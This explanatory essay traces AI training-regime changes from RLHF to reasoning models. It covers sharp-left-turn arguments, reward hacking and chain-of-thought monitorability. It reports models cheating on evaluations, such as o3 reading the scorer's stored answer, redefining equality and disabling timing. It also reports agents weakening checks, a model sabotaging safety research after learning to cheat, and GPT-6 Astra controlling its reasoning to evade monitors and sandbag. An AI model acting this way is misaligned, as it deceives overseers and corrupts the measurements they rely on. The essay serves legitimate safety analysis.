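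Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected to dropping evolution as evidence altogether. By that standard, he wrote, people would have to give up almost every argument from past cases. He also asked readers to imagine a world where civilisation had grown gradually over millions of years and humans consciously tried to maximise their descendants. Everyone would find that reassuring about AI, he argued, so the real history ought to be worrying. Pope replied that such a world is close to impossible, and that seeing it would overturn almost everything he believes about how learning systems gain abilities.

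Pope has the stronger argument in this exchange, because he gives a mechanism for the human leap and shows that AI training lacks it. This removes one piece of evidence for a sharp left turn, but it is not evidence that AI will avoid one.

### Fast change by other routes

Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, either because AIs take over much of the research that makes AI more capable or because they seek out new training data to give themselves new skills. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to manage, because developers can already experiment with early forms of both. In his rejoinder, he stressed that a sharp left turn requires existing alignment to break, as well as rapid progress.

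He judged AI-led research by experience with human-led research. He listed eight alignment techniques, including RLHF, and eleven recent capability advances, and said he expected no advance to conflict catastrophically with any technique. Some advances would require adjustments; a model that looks up documents while writing, for example, might need different RLHF settings. But he thought ordinary engineering could handle these adjustments, particularly since the researchers behind the advances had not even tried to keep them compatible with alignment methods. His main exception was interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, because a new architecture may need new tools.

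This is one of the best optimistic arguments, but it applies less well to regime changes than it seems to. Pope's eleven advances include better use of computing power, more stable arithmetic and faster substitutes for parts of the network, but none gives the model a new kind of reward. He says that choices of architecture seem neutral with respect to values, unlike choices of data. He also considers AI-refined training data the riskier of his two routes, because feedback loops could carry a model away from human values. A regime change alters the data, the reward or both, so it is more like the route he worried about than the eleven advances he found reassuring.

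Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), agreed that evolution is a poor analogy but thought Pope had left out part of what made humans different. Pope emphasises that people pass ideas on, but they also judge which ideas make sense and build on the good ones without limit. Byrnes thought that publicly available AIs in early 2025 did not do all of this to any significant degree. He expected later ones to, and suggested that the transition might come from a new training approach. He guessed that it would take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but that people would waste the time.

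Byrnes also describes the opposite view, that alignment generalises further than capability, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge. On this view, it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. For example, Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. If an AI can learn such preferences from people, it may apply them even to abilities that no person has. Pessimists question whether the AI really holds the preference or has learned something that only looks like it in familiar situations.

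### OpenAI's continuous view and its critics

By early 2025, OpenAI had written that it no longer saw AGI as a discontinuous moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to transforming the world. Under that earlier view, developers could practise for the moment only by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify. OpenAI had done this with GPT-2, which it at first declined to release for fear of misuse. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that releasing them helps safety.

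OpenAI described models that reason in a chain of thought as a "new paradigm", and said it wanted to make them safe by learning from their use in the real world. So it treated a change of training regime as part of continuous progress. This is in tension with its own warning that lessons from other training methods are not definitive. OpenAI also said that if the risks were too great for ordinary release, it might test models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release an AI's outputs but not the AI itself.

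MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from a series in which each author speaks only for themselves, questioned what "continuous" meant. In AI forecasting, progress is continuous if it follows the trend people would have extrapolated from past data, even if it is fast. OpenAI itself expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years and to leave it more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s. Being able to predict such an upheaval would not make it manageable.

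The MIRI response also accused OpenAI of reversing the burden of proof. The author thought the company should have to show that its plan was safe before continuing. OpenAI hoped to use more capable AI to help align superintelligence, but admitted that nobody had proved this would work. An AI capable enough to solve alignment might also be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows which ability would arrive first. OpenAI can fairly reply that some evidence is available only from building and testing systems, but it would still need a way to recognise when the next experiment would be unsafe.

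Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, was friendlier to OpenAI's approach. He supported releasing models step by step under the conditions of the time, with proper precautions. But he thought progress had already included several abrupt changes, and gave GPT-3, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research as plausible examples. He worried that safety measures might stop working between one model and the next, or no longer match the threats. He also thought this would probably happen just as failures became much more dangerous, because greater capability would cause both.

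Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had drawn the wrong lesson from GPT-2. The fears about that model now look silly, but nobody knew beforehand that they were mistaken, and a cautious release let OpenAI find out while it could still turn the model off. He supported iterative deployment on the condition that developers also use it to judge when to stop. He added that developers can responsibly deploy a closed model, whose weights they keep private, far more aggressively than an open one because they have better options if something goes wrong.

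He also pointed out that a release affects the wider industry as well as the developer's knowledge, as when ChatGPT set off a surge of use and spending. A release can therefore teach a company something about safety while encouraging rivals to move faster, leaving the company less time to use what it learned.

### Choosing a regime and foreseeing its effects

Optimists argue that regime changes suit iteration because developers choose them. Choice does help, since a developer can try a new reward on a small model, keep the old model in service and compare the two. But a developer can choose when to switch without knowing what the switch will produce. OpenAI chose every part of the GPT-4o update, and each part looked like an improvement, yet it did not foresee how they would combine.

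Byrnes illustrates the same gap with a fictional designer called Ev, who creates human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She chooses how their brains learn and what they find rewarding, such as sweet food and freedom from pain. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design, and finds that it works well. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal contraception. Ev had chosen both the learning method and the rewards, but humans had invented options that her tests had not included.

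A fair objection is that Ev went away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their AIs and step in. Byrnes agrees that this makes a large difference. But the optimistic argument is weakest for long-horizon training, which deliberately produces systems that do more between human checks, whereas developers can read a chatbot's answer before anyone acts on it. In 2026, OpenAI's evaluations of long-running models missed failures that appeared in internal use, an early example of this difficulty.

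When choosing a reward, developers can often work out what it will directly encourage. Researchers expected human ratings to reward flattery, and Gao and colleagues could predict roughly how far developers could optimize a model against a learned reward before quality fell. Developers find it harder to predict what motives a model will acquire, or what it will do in a situation that training never covered.

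Small trials help with this but can mislead. In the o3 run that Højmark and colleagues studied, beliefs about the grader influenced a late checkpoint far more than an early one. A developer who stopped a trial of the regime at the early checkpoint would have noticed the effect but badly underestimated it.

Developers can iterate on a regime they do not fully understand if they can detect its surprises and undo them, as they often can with ordinary failures. Before a critical attempt, the safest policy would be to avoid changing regime, but developers can follow it only if they know that the attempt is coming, and Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know. Within a familiar regime, developers can estimate a new model's abilities from smaller ones. A new regime makes those estimates less reliable, so a developer might make a critical attempt by switching regimes and not realise it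 until the model was already running.

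## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, September 2024 to 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, making public the first large change of training regime since RLHF. Earlier chat models started their answers at once, but OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1-preview to work through a problem in a chain of thought first, so that it could try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares GPT-4o with o1, the stronger model that followed the preview. On AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors and o1 did better than 89%.

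Whether this was a discontinuity depends on the measure. A gain of 62 percentage points is bigger than most of the jumps Shah and colleagues found in the literature. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that early reasoning training raised scores on three science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. On a broader index of capabilities, the change looks more like faster steady progress than a sudden jump. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

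OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. So progress was continuous when measured against the new regime's inputs, but nobody could have predicted it from a chart of pretraining compute, and forecasts based on scaling were little help in predicting this kind of change.

The early safety results were encouraging. OpenAI taught o1-preview the company's safety rules and how to reason about them. The model responded safely to 93% of difficult prompts, including attempts to trick it into harmful answers, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. In its announcement of these results, OpenAI also mentioned in passing that pre-release tests had found "interesting instances of reward hacking".

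### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about its own reasoning model, R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first version, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without any human examples of good reasoning. Each training step had four parts:

1. Take 32 questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and programming-contest tasks.
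2. Have the model write 16 answers to each, with a chain of thought before every answer.
3. Score each answer by fixed rules. One rule rewards a correct final answer, or code that passes a set of tests. The other rewards putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.
4. Compare each answer's score with the scores of the other answers to the same question, and make the better ones more likely.

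The comparison in the last part uses a quantity called the advantage. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, and each gets one further point if it is correct:

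| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

If the answers are all right or all wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A rare success on a hard question is reinforced most strongly, which is why the method is good at teaching new skills. But the formula uses only the rewards, so if no honest attempt solves a problem and one attempt fools the checker, that attempt gets the full +3.87.

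R1-Zero's training also restrained the model less than InstructGPT's did. Guo and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from a reference model, but they replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. Over the 10,400-step run, this penalty limited how fast the model changed but not how far it ended up from where it began.

R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew much longer even though no one rewarded length. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering its work. Accuracy and length also jumped around step 8,200 because the researchers had just doubled the maximum length of an answer.

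R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, Guo and colleagues first trained the model on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, accepting a slight loss in performance. This is a small example of a correction loop working in a new regime, in which the researchers saw a fault, found a likely cause, and fixed it before release.

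DeepSeek's researchers chose automatic checks for R1's reasoning tasks partly because they had seen models exploit learned reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning. They still needed a learned judge for helpfulness and harmlessness, but used the judge's preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against those scores risked reward hacking. These choices limited a known weakness of the old regime, but the new regime had a different one, which was unlikely to appear on R1's tasks.

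### Five companies in 165 days

DeepSeek was the first to follow OpenAI, previewing R1 in November 2024. Users could watch R1's reasoning as it happened, while OpenAI showed only a summary, according to The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China*. Google's first reasoning model used techniques that o1 pioneered, according to Semafor's *Google unveils its first reasoning AI model based on Gemini 2.0*. Google built it on an ordinary model it had released less than a month earlier (SiliconANGLE, *Google debuts reasoning-optimized Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model*, 2024).

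| Date | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental | Google | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 158 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 |

Elon Musk presented Grok 3 in a livestream (Axios, *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot*, 2025), and xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) attributes the model's reasoning to large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced a model that could answer almost immediately or think at length first, along with Claude Code, a tool to which users could delegate substantial programming work.

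These gaps probably make imitation look faster than it was, since rivals may have been working on similar methods before September and some of the releases were previews. Even so, five companies had released reasoning models within five and a half months of the first one, whereas RLHF took more than five years to go from simulated robots to a mass product. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw chains of thought partly to keep a competitive advantage, but this did not hold its rivals back for long.

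The January release of R1 also made the change hard to reverse. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed about as well as o1, published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, and allowed people to train other models on R1's outputs. After that, no single company could have withdrawn the regime if someone had found a serious flaw in it.

### An old failure returns

Researchers had known for years that programs trained by reinforcement learning can exploit a badly chosen automatic reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case, a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same targets again and again for reward, instead of finishing the course.

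In its 2020 collection of such cases, DeepMind traced the boat's behaviour to reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". In the simplest version, every position $s$ has a value $\Phi(s)$, and moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. A boat that returns to its starting point then earns a total of zero from the shaping. The green blocks in CoastRunners rewarded the boat on every lap, so their rewards were not potential-based.

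Chat models had fewer opportunities for this failure, known in the older literature as specification gaming. They sometimes flattered or bluffed, but they could only write text and couldn't reach the scoring process. A model that writes and runs code can often reach it. The tests may be files in the same folder as its work, or the right answer may be somewhere in the computer's memory. Developers also have no formula like the one for shaping to determine which tests are enough to guarantee that a program does what its users want.

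R1 mostly avoided the problem. In mathematics, a model can do little to get the mark except produce the right number. R1 couldn't use tools, and Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, not for safety reasons. They planned to fix this in later versions. Developers who wanted a useful programming agent had to train it on software engineering tasks.

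The old cases were an imperfect warning, however, because the boat-racing program had no concept of a race and so could not recognize that its behavior was unintended. People could reasonably have hoped that a language model, which can explain in great detail what its users want, would behave differently.

### METR's tests of o3

Evidence from 2025 contradicted this hope. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, found OpenAI's o3 cheating on its evaluations before OpenAI released the model. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several examples. In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip, and a scorer compared the code's output with a known correct answer. Its code searched the running program for the answer that the scorer had already calculated and returned it. The code also disabled the mechanism that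 made the timing accurate, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison with the right answer came out true.

How often o3 cheated varied widely by task. On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, though those tasks may also have been harder. Both explanations fit R1's formula, in which a cheat earns the most where honest success is rare. The figures come from an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results from the released one.

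METR probably missed some cases of cheating. On HCAST it used another model to flag suspicious runs, and on RE-Bench it looked first for implausibly high scores. When it tried both methods on the same set of runs by an older Claude model, it found five cases in total. The model used for flagging caught four of them, and the search for high scores caught three.

The cheating did not come from a misunderstanding. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task was in line with what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its behaviour was fine. METR also tried adding different instructions to one task and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for MIRI, reproduces the results:

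| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Researchers will use the code in work on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

METR ran each version only 20 times, so differences of 10 or 15 points could easily be chance, and the request to use intended methods may not actually have increased cheating. But nothing in the table suggests that asking helps much. The Alzheimer's version was contrived, as METR admits, and o3 might have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real. For comparison, METR had paid people to do its tasks, with bonuses for high scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

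METR was not training o3 in these tests, so nothing o3 did could earn it reward. METR takes the cheating as evidence of what o3 had learned earlier. METR's tasks resemble the ones developers use for reinforcement learning more than the conversations they use to teach a model to follow instructions. On this account, o3 had learned to respect its users' wishes in conversations and to get the score in tasks like METR's. In Højmark and colleagues' study, the grader had a growing influence on o3, which supports this account.

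A small independent check suggests that the problem came with the regime but could be reduced within it. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* (2025) compared five models in four scenarios, one adapted from METR's RE-Bench and two from tests by Palisade, another research group. o3 cheated by far the most, followed by o1-preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, cheated more than both the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released three months after Claude 3.7. Anthropic may therefore have reduced the problem within one generation. The evidence is thin, though, because the judge was a Claude model working from a single prompt, and small changes to the scenarios had large effects.

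METR considered the cheating it saw fairly harmless, since the resulting code usually failed in obvious ways and o3 described openly what it was doing. It worried more that models that aim for the score rather than the intended result might later speed up AI capability research much more than alignment research. Capability research has clear measures of success, such as how fast a program runs, while alignment research has few. This would be a problem for plans such as Google DeepMind's, which rely on AI to help safety work keep up.

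### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined a more worrying possibility, that a model which learns to cheat might also change in other ways. "Emergent misalignment" means bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated situations. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues let a model learn to reward hack on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses to train its own models, then tested its behaviour in situations unrelated to passing tests.

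According to Rogero's summary of the findings, learning to cheat drastically increased other misbehaviour. The model deceived people, disrupted the systems monitoring it and sabotaged safety research, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. A flaw in the marking of programming exercises had affected the model's behaviour in general, which is much more serious than code that fails to run.

The researchers then tried the obvious repair, RLHF, which removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who checked the repair by chatting with the model would have concluded that it had worked. Yudkowsky had warned of this in general terms, saying that some failures would return after a fix that seemed successful. The experiment also qualifies Quintin Pope's expectation that advances in capability would not conflict badly with existing alignment techniques.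 RLHF still worked on conversations under the new regime, but developers were using reinforcement learning to make models act in settings unlike conversations.

A stranger remedy, inoculation prompting, was more successful. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still exploit a faulty test, but it is then following its instructions rather than breaking a rule. If training strengthens a habit of doing what the instructions allow, rather than a habit of ignoring them when that earns reward, the misbehaviour has less reason to spread. Developers can also still see which of their tests are easy to exploit.

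But this explanation is partly a guess. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it as one defence among several. He also cites Dubiński and colleagues, who reported in April 2026 that common interventions against emergent misalignment can hide it until something in the context triggers it. The method targets the spread of bad behaviour, so developers still have to deal with the cheating itself.

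They can do that by making tests harder to exploit, which most researchers agree helps. METR recommended using a monitor to find cheats and then repairing the scoring code, rather than punishing the model for cheats the monitor catches, because punishment may teach the model to cheat less visibly. But one repair may not be enough. When the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, its agents looked for other commands to get around the block.

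A flaw can also persist after the reward that caused it is gone. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT developed an odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced it to a reward model for a "Nerdy" personality, which happened to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. OpenAI had used some of those answers to fine-tune new models, which then did the same. The habit was harmless, but replacing the faulty reward would not have been enough to remove it, because OpenAI would also have had to clean the training data.

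### Reward hacking in 2026

The figures from 2025 are already old, and later ones are not obviously better. Rogero collects several:

| When | Who tested | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2026 | METR | Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of a test called MirrorCode |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Worked out which web-research test it was taking and went looking for the answer key in 18 runs, succeeding in two |
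| June 2026 | Cursor, a maker of programming tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | Retrieved a known solution, instead of working one out, in 63% of its successes on a programming test |
| June 2026 | METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheated more often than any other public model on the same set-up |

These percentages cannot be compared directly with o3's, because the tasks differ and some offer far more opportunity to cheat. Cursor also relied on another model to judge which solutions were retrieved. Rogero's review is a collection of cases from an organisation that is very pessimistic about AI, so it does not show how common cheating is overall. But METR found the cheating bad enough that it no longer considered its results a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. Cheating on such tests directly harms iteration by making it harder for developers to decide how cautious to be, since they rely partly on measurements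 of what a model can do.

Evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found the same pattern in their benchmark, except for Anthropic's models. Zhao and colleagues tested coding agents on longer projects and found that more capable models cheated less. The exceptions for OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that how a developer trains its models can outweigh the general trend. However, Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions, so good results on today's tasks may not last.

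Cheating also occurs outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation, studied records of people using coding agents for real work and found that some agents exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on what they did. In nearly 2% of sessions the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, and people now run a very large number of such sessions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further and attacked outside companies, apparently to cheat on a test, though by then developers were also training for long autonomous tasks.

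### How far the correction got

Researchers had anticipated this failure better than almost any other. They had described it eight years before o1-preview, knew its cause and had many examples. OpenAI saw it in its first reasoning model before release. Researchers did not anticipate that a model could know what its users wanted and cheat anyway, or that cheating at programming would make it more likely to sabotage safety research. The second effect is more dangerous, and researchers demonstrated it only after every major developer had adopted the regime.

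Companies introduced the regime somewhat gradually. OpenAI started with a preview, and R1's training began with problems that were hard to cheat on. But R1's training avoided software engineering because of technical convenience rather than caution, and Anthropic launched a programming agent on the same day as its first reasoning model. The regime spread from one company to five in five and a half months, which was too short a time to learn much from the first company's experience.

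Monitoring worked better under this regime than under RLHF. Users noticed the problem with GPT-4o after its release, whereas an outside organisation found o3's cheating before release, could explain how the cheats worked, and could often read the model's own account of them. This depended on o3 being open about what it was doing, which developers cannot count on.

The correction was slow. Fourteen months passed between OpenAI's first mention of reward hacking in o1-preview and Anthropic's report of a partial remedy. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 even though METR had already found it cheating. Pessimists can fairly say that companies went ahead with a regime whose main flaw they knew about. But competition is probably not the whole explanation. METR points out that developers lose money when their models cheat, because customers want code that works, and that the behaviour persisted across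 several companies anyway. Developers had good reason to fix the problem but could not fix it completely. Going more slowly would have helped only if they had used the time to look for a complete fix, and they had not found one when they began to train models for tasks lasting hours or days.

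## The attempt to keep reasoning readable, 2025 and 2026

METR could explain how o3 cheated because o3 described its plans in plain English. Two known changes might make models better or cheaper but leave people unable to follow their reasoning. In 2025, researchers from several rival companies asked developers to weigh that loss before making either change. Their request set up the most direct test so far of whether developers can turn down a training regime that would help them.

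### Why people can read a model's reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why a chain of thought can reveal a model's intent to misbehave. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks in which information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A transformer can carry a result back to its lower layers only by writing it down as text and reading it again, so the model needs a chain of thought for hard tasks, and a long enough plan has to pass through it. On easier tasks the model could keep its reasoning inside the network, but it often writes it out anyway. Monitoring is less dependable on these tasks because a later model may stop writing its reasoning out.

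Models' reasoning is readable because they learn to write from human language. It is fairly candid because RL on checkable tasks scores only the result, so a model that writes "Let's hack" before cheating gets the same reward as one that cheats without writing it.

### Two ways to lose it

Developers have sensible reasons to start scoring the reasoning itself. A reward for brevity saves computation, and a reward for valid steps might help on tasks whose results are hard to check. DeepSeek had already done this in a small way when it rewarded R1 for staying in one language.

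*CoT Monitoring* reports that OpenAI's researchers became interested in monitoring because their agents found more complex ways to reward hack as training grew. Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes the warning OpenAI drew from this work in March 2025: penalising thoughts about reward hacking may improve performance in the short run, but some of the misbehaviour continues and the model can learn to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore advised against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of advanced models.

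A model could also stop reasoning in words. Hao and colleagues explored one such design, Coconut, in December 2024. It reasons in a continuous latent space, working with long lists of internal numbers instead of text. AI safety researchers often call this "neuralese".

A looped transformer goes part of the way. It sends each token (a word or a fragment of one) through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. If a network has $L$ layers and runs a block of $b$ of them $k$ times, each token passes through

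$$D = L + (k-1)b$$

layers. Take a network of 100 layers with a block of 20, numbers chosen only for illustration. Two passes through the block give a depth of 120, six give 200 and a hundred give 2,080. With six passes, the model can do twice as many steps of work before writing anything down. With a hundred, it might do most of its planning out of sight. Only $k$ differs between these designs, although training may become difficult as it grows.

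Companies have good commercial reasons to want hidden reasoning. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and that many business customers complain about the cost of advanced models. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for rivals to train their own models on a company's outputs.

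### The call of July 2025

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability (how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning), publish the results with each model, and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. A developer with a new architecture whose reasoning nobody could read might consider whether to proceed, and explain its decision if it released the model. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. But if scoring the reasoning made a model far better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, they thought the developer might reasonably accept the loss. They asked for no promises, and worried that a firm commitment to keep reasoning exactly as it was could rule out better safety methods.

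The 41 authors included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of them, as were Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the call. All of them spoke for themselves, not their employers. Nobody from DeepSeek or xAI signed, though both companies had reasoning models.

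Researchers soon produced some of the tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a capable language model grade reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced another set of tests. Part of the reporting is now mandatory for companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI. They must send the European AI Office a report on each model's evaluations by the time they release it, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

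In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that since o1-preview OpenAI has also "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". The company hid the raw reasoning from users so that nobody would later press it to make the text look respectable. Pachocki says that preventing rivals from copying the model was a secondary reason. Because hiding the text served both purposes, the rule was fairly easy to adopt. The rule applies only to the reward, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still build a model that reasons in numbers rather than words.

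### Breaking the rule by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule. During reinforcement learning, some graders, which were language models that helped set the reward, could read the reasoning of models that OpenAI later released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of the disclosure and assessed it in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts. OpenAI discovered the error only after building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training.

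OpenAI then looked for damage and found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages and did not change when OpenAI reran the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the error had raised. The remaining doubt comes from the size of the training run. OpenAI's comparison of graders could have missed an effect on 1% of the scores. If the run used ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's rough guess, the number of tokens under pressure could have been as high as

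$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

This is plausibly more reinforcement learning than was used in almost any research on how quickly such pressure makes reasoning less reliable. Redwood put the chance that the models had learned to leave out alarming thoughts, such as a wish for power, at perhaps 3%. Such a narrow change might not show up in OpenAI's overall measure.

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. It reported that its reward function had access to about 8% of chains of thought in training Claude Mythos, and that the error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It had already found a separate, smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6. Redwood argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that, after finding that one, the company should have changed its procedures enough to prevent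 another.

Both companies reported these errors themselves, and there is no good evidence that the errors did much harm. But each company released several models before noticing that it had trained them in a way it was trying to avoid. A developer that decides against a training regime therefore also has to check that its training follows that decision. OpenAI built an automatic check only after the rule had failed.

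Pressure can also reach the reasoning indirectly. Rewarding models for good answers sometimes changes how they reason. Developers also train new models partly on the outputs of old ones, which may pass on any damage. Redwood thinks either effect could easily matter more than the accidental grading, and warns against focusing too much on direct scoring.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this inability as reassuring, because a model that can't control its own reasoning probably can't disguise it either. OpenAI began publishing a score for models' ability to control their reasoning with GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

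By September the news was much worse. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the system card (the safety report published with a model), quotes how often each of three OpenAI models succeeded in controlling its reasoning, for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Reasoning successfully controlled |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

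OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published as the company began releasing Astra on 3 September, adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so the danger may mostly involve tasks that need little written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who had since joined OpenAI, said that monitors that see a model's actions as well as its reasoning still worked reliably in practice.

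OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches, so the result would have been the same if Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor had caught half as much. This probably isn't the full explanation, since Astra also did better in behavioural tests. Still, a decline in monitorability makes every later safety result harder to interpret, including the check at the end of a correction loop.

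Nobody has fully explained the decline. Pachocki gives three causes: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers do have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Korbak found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which did not happen with earlier models. OpenAI does not think architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning was responsible.

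*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability doesn't explain the whole drop, which is larger than the earlier trend would suggest. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes. The commentary gives an expected figure of 5 to 9 minutes, based on Astra's general ability. The institute had little time for its tests and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

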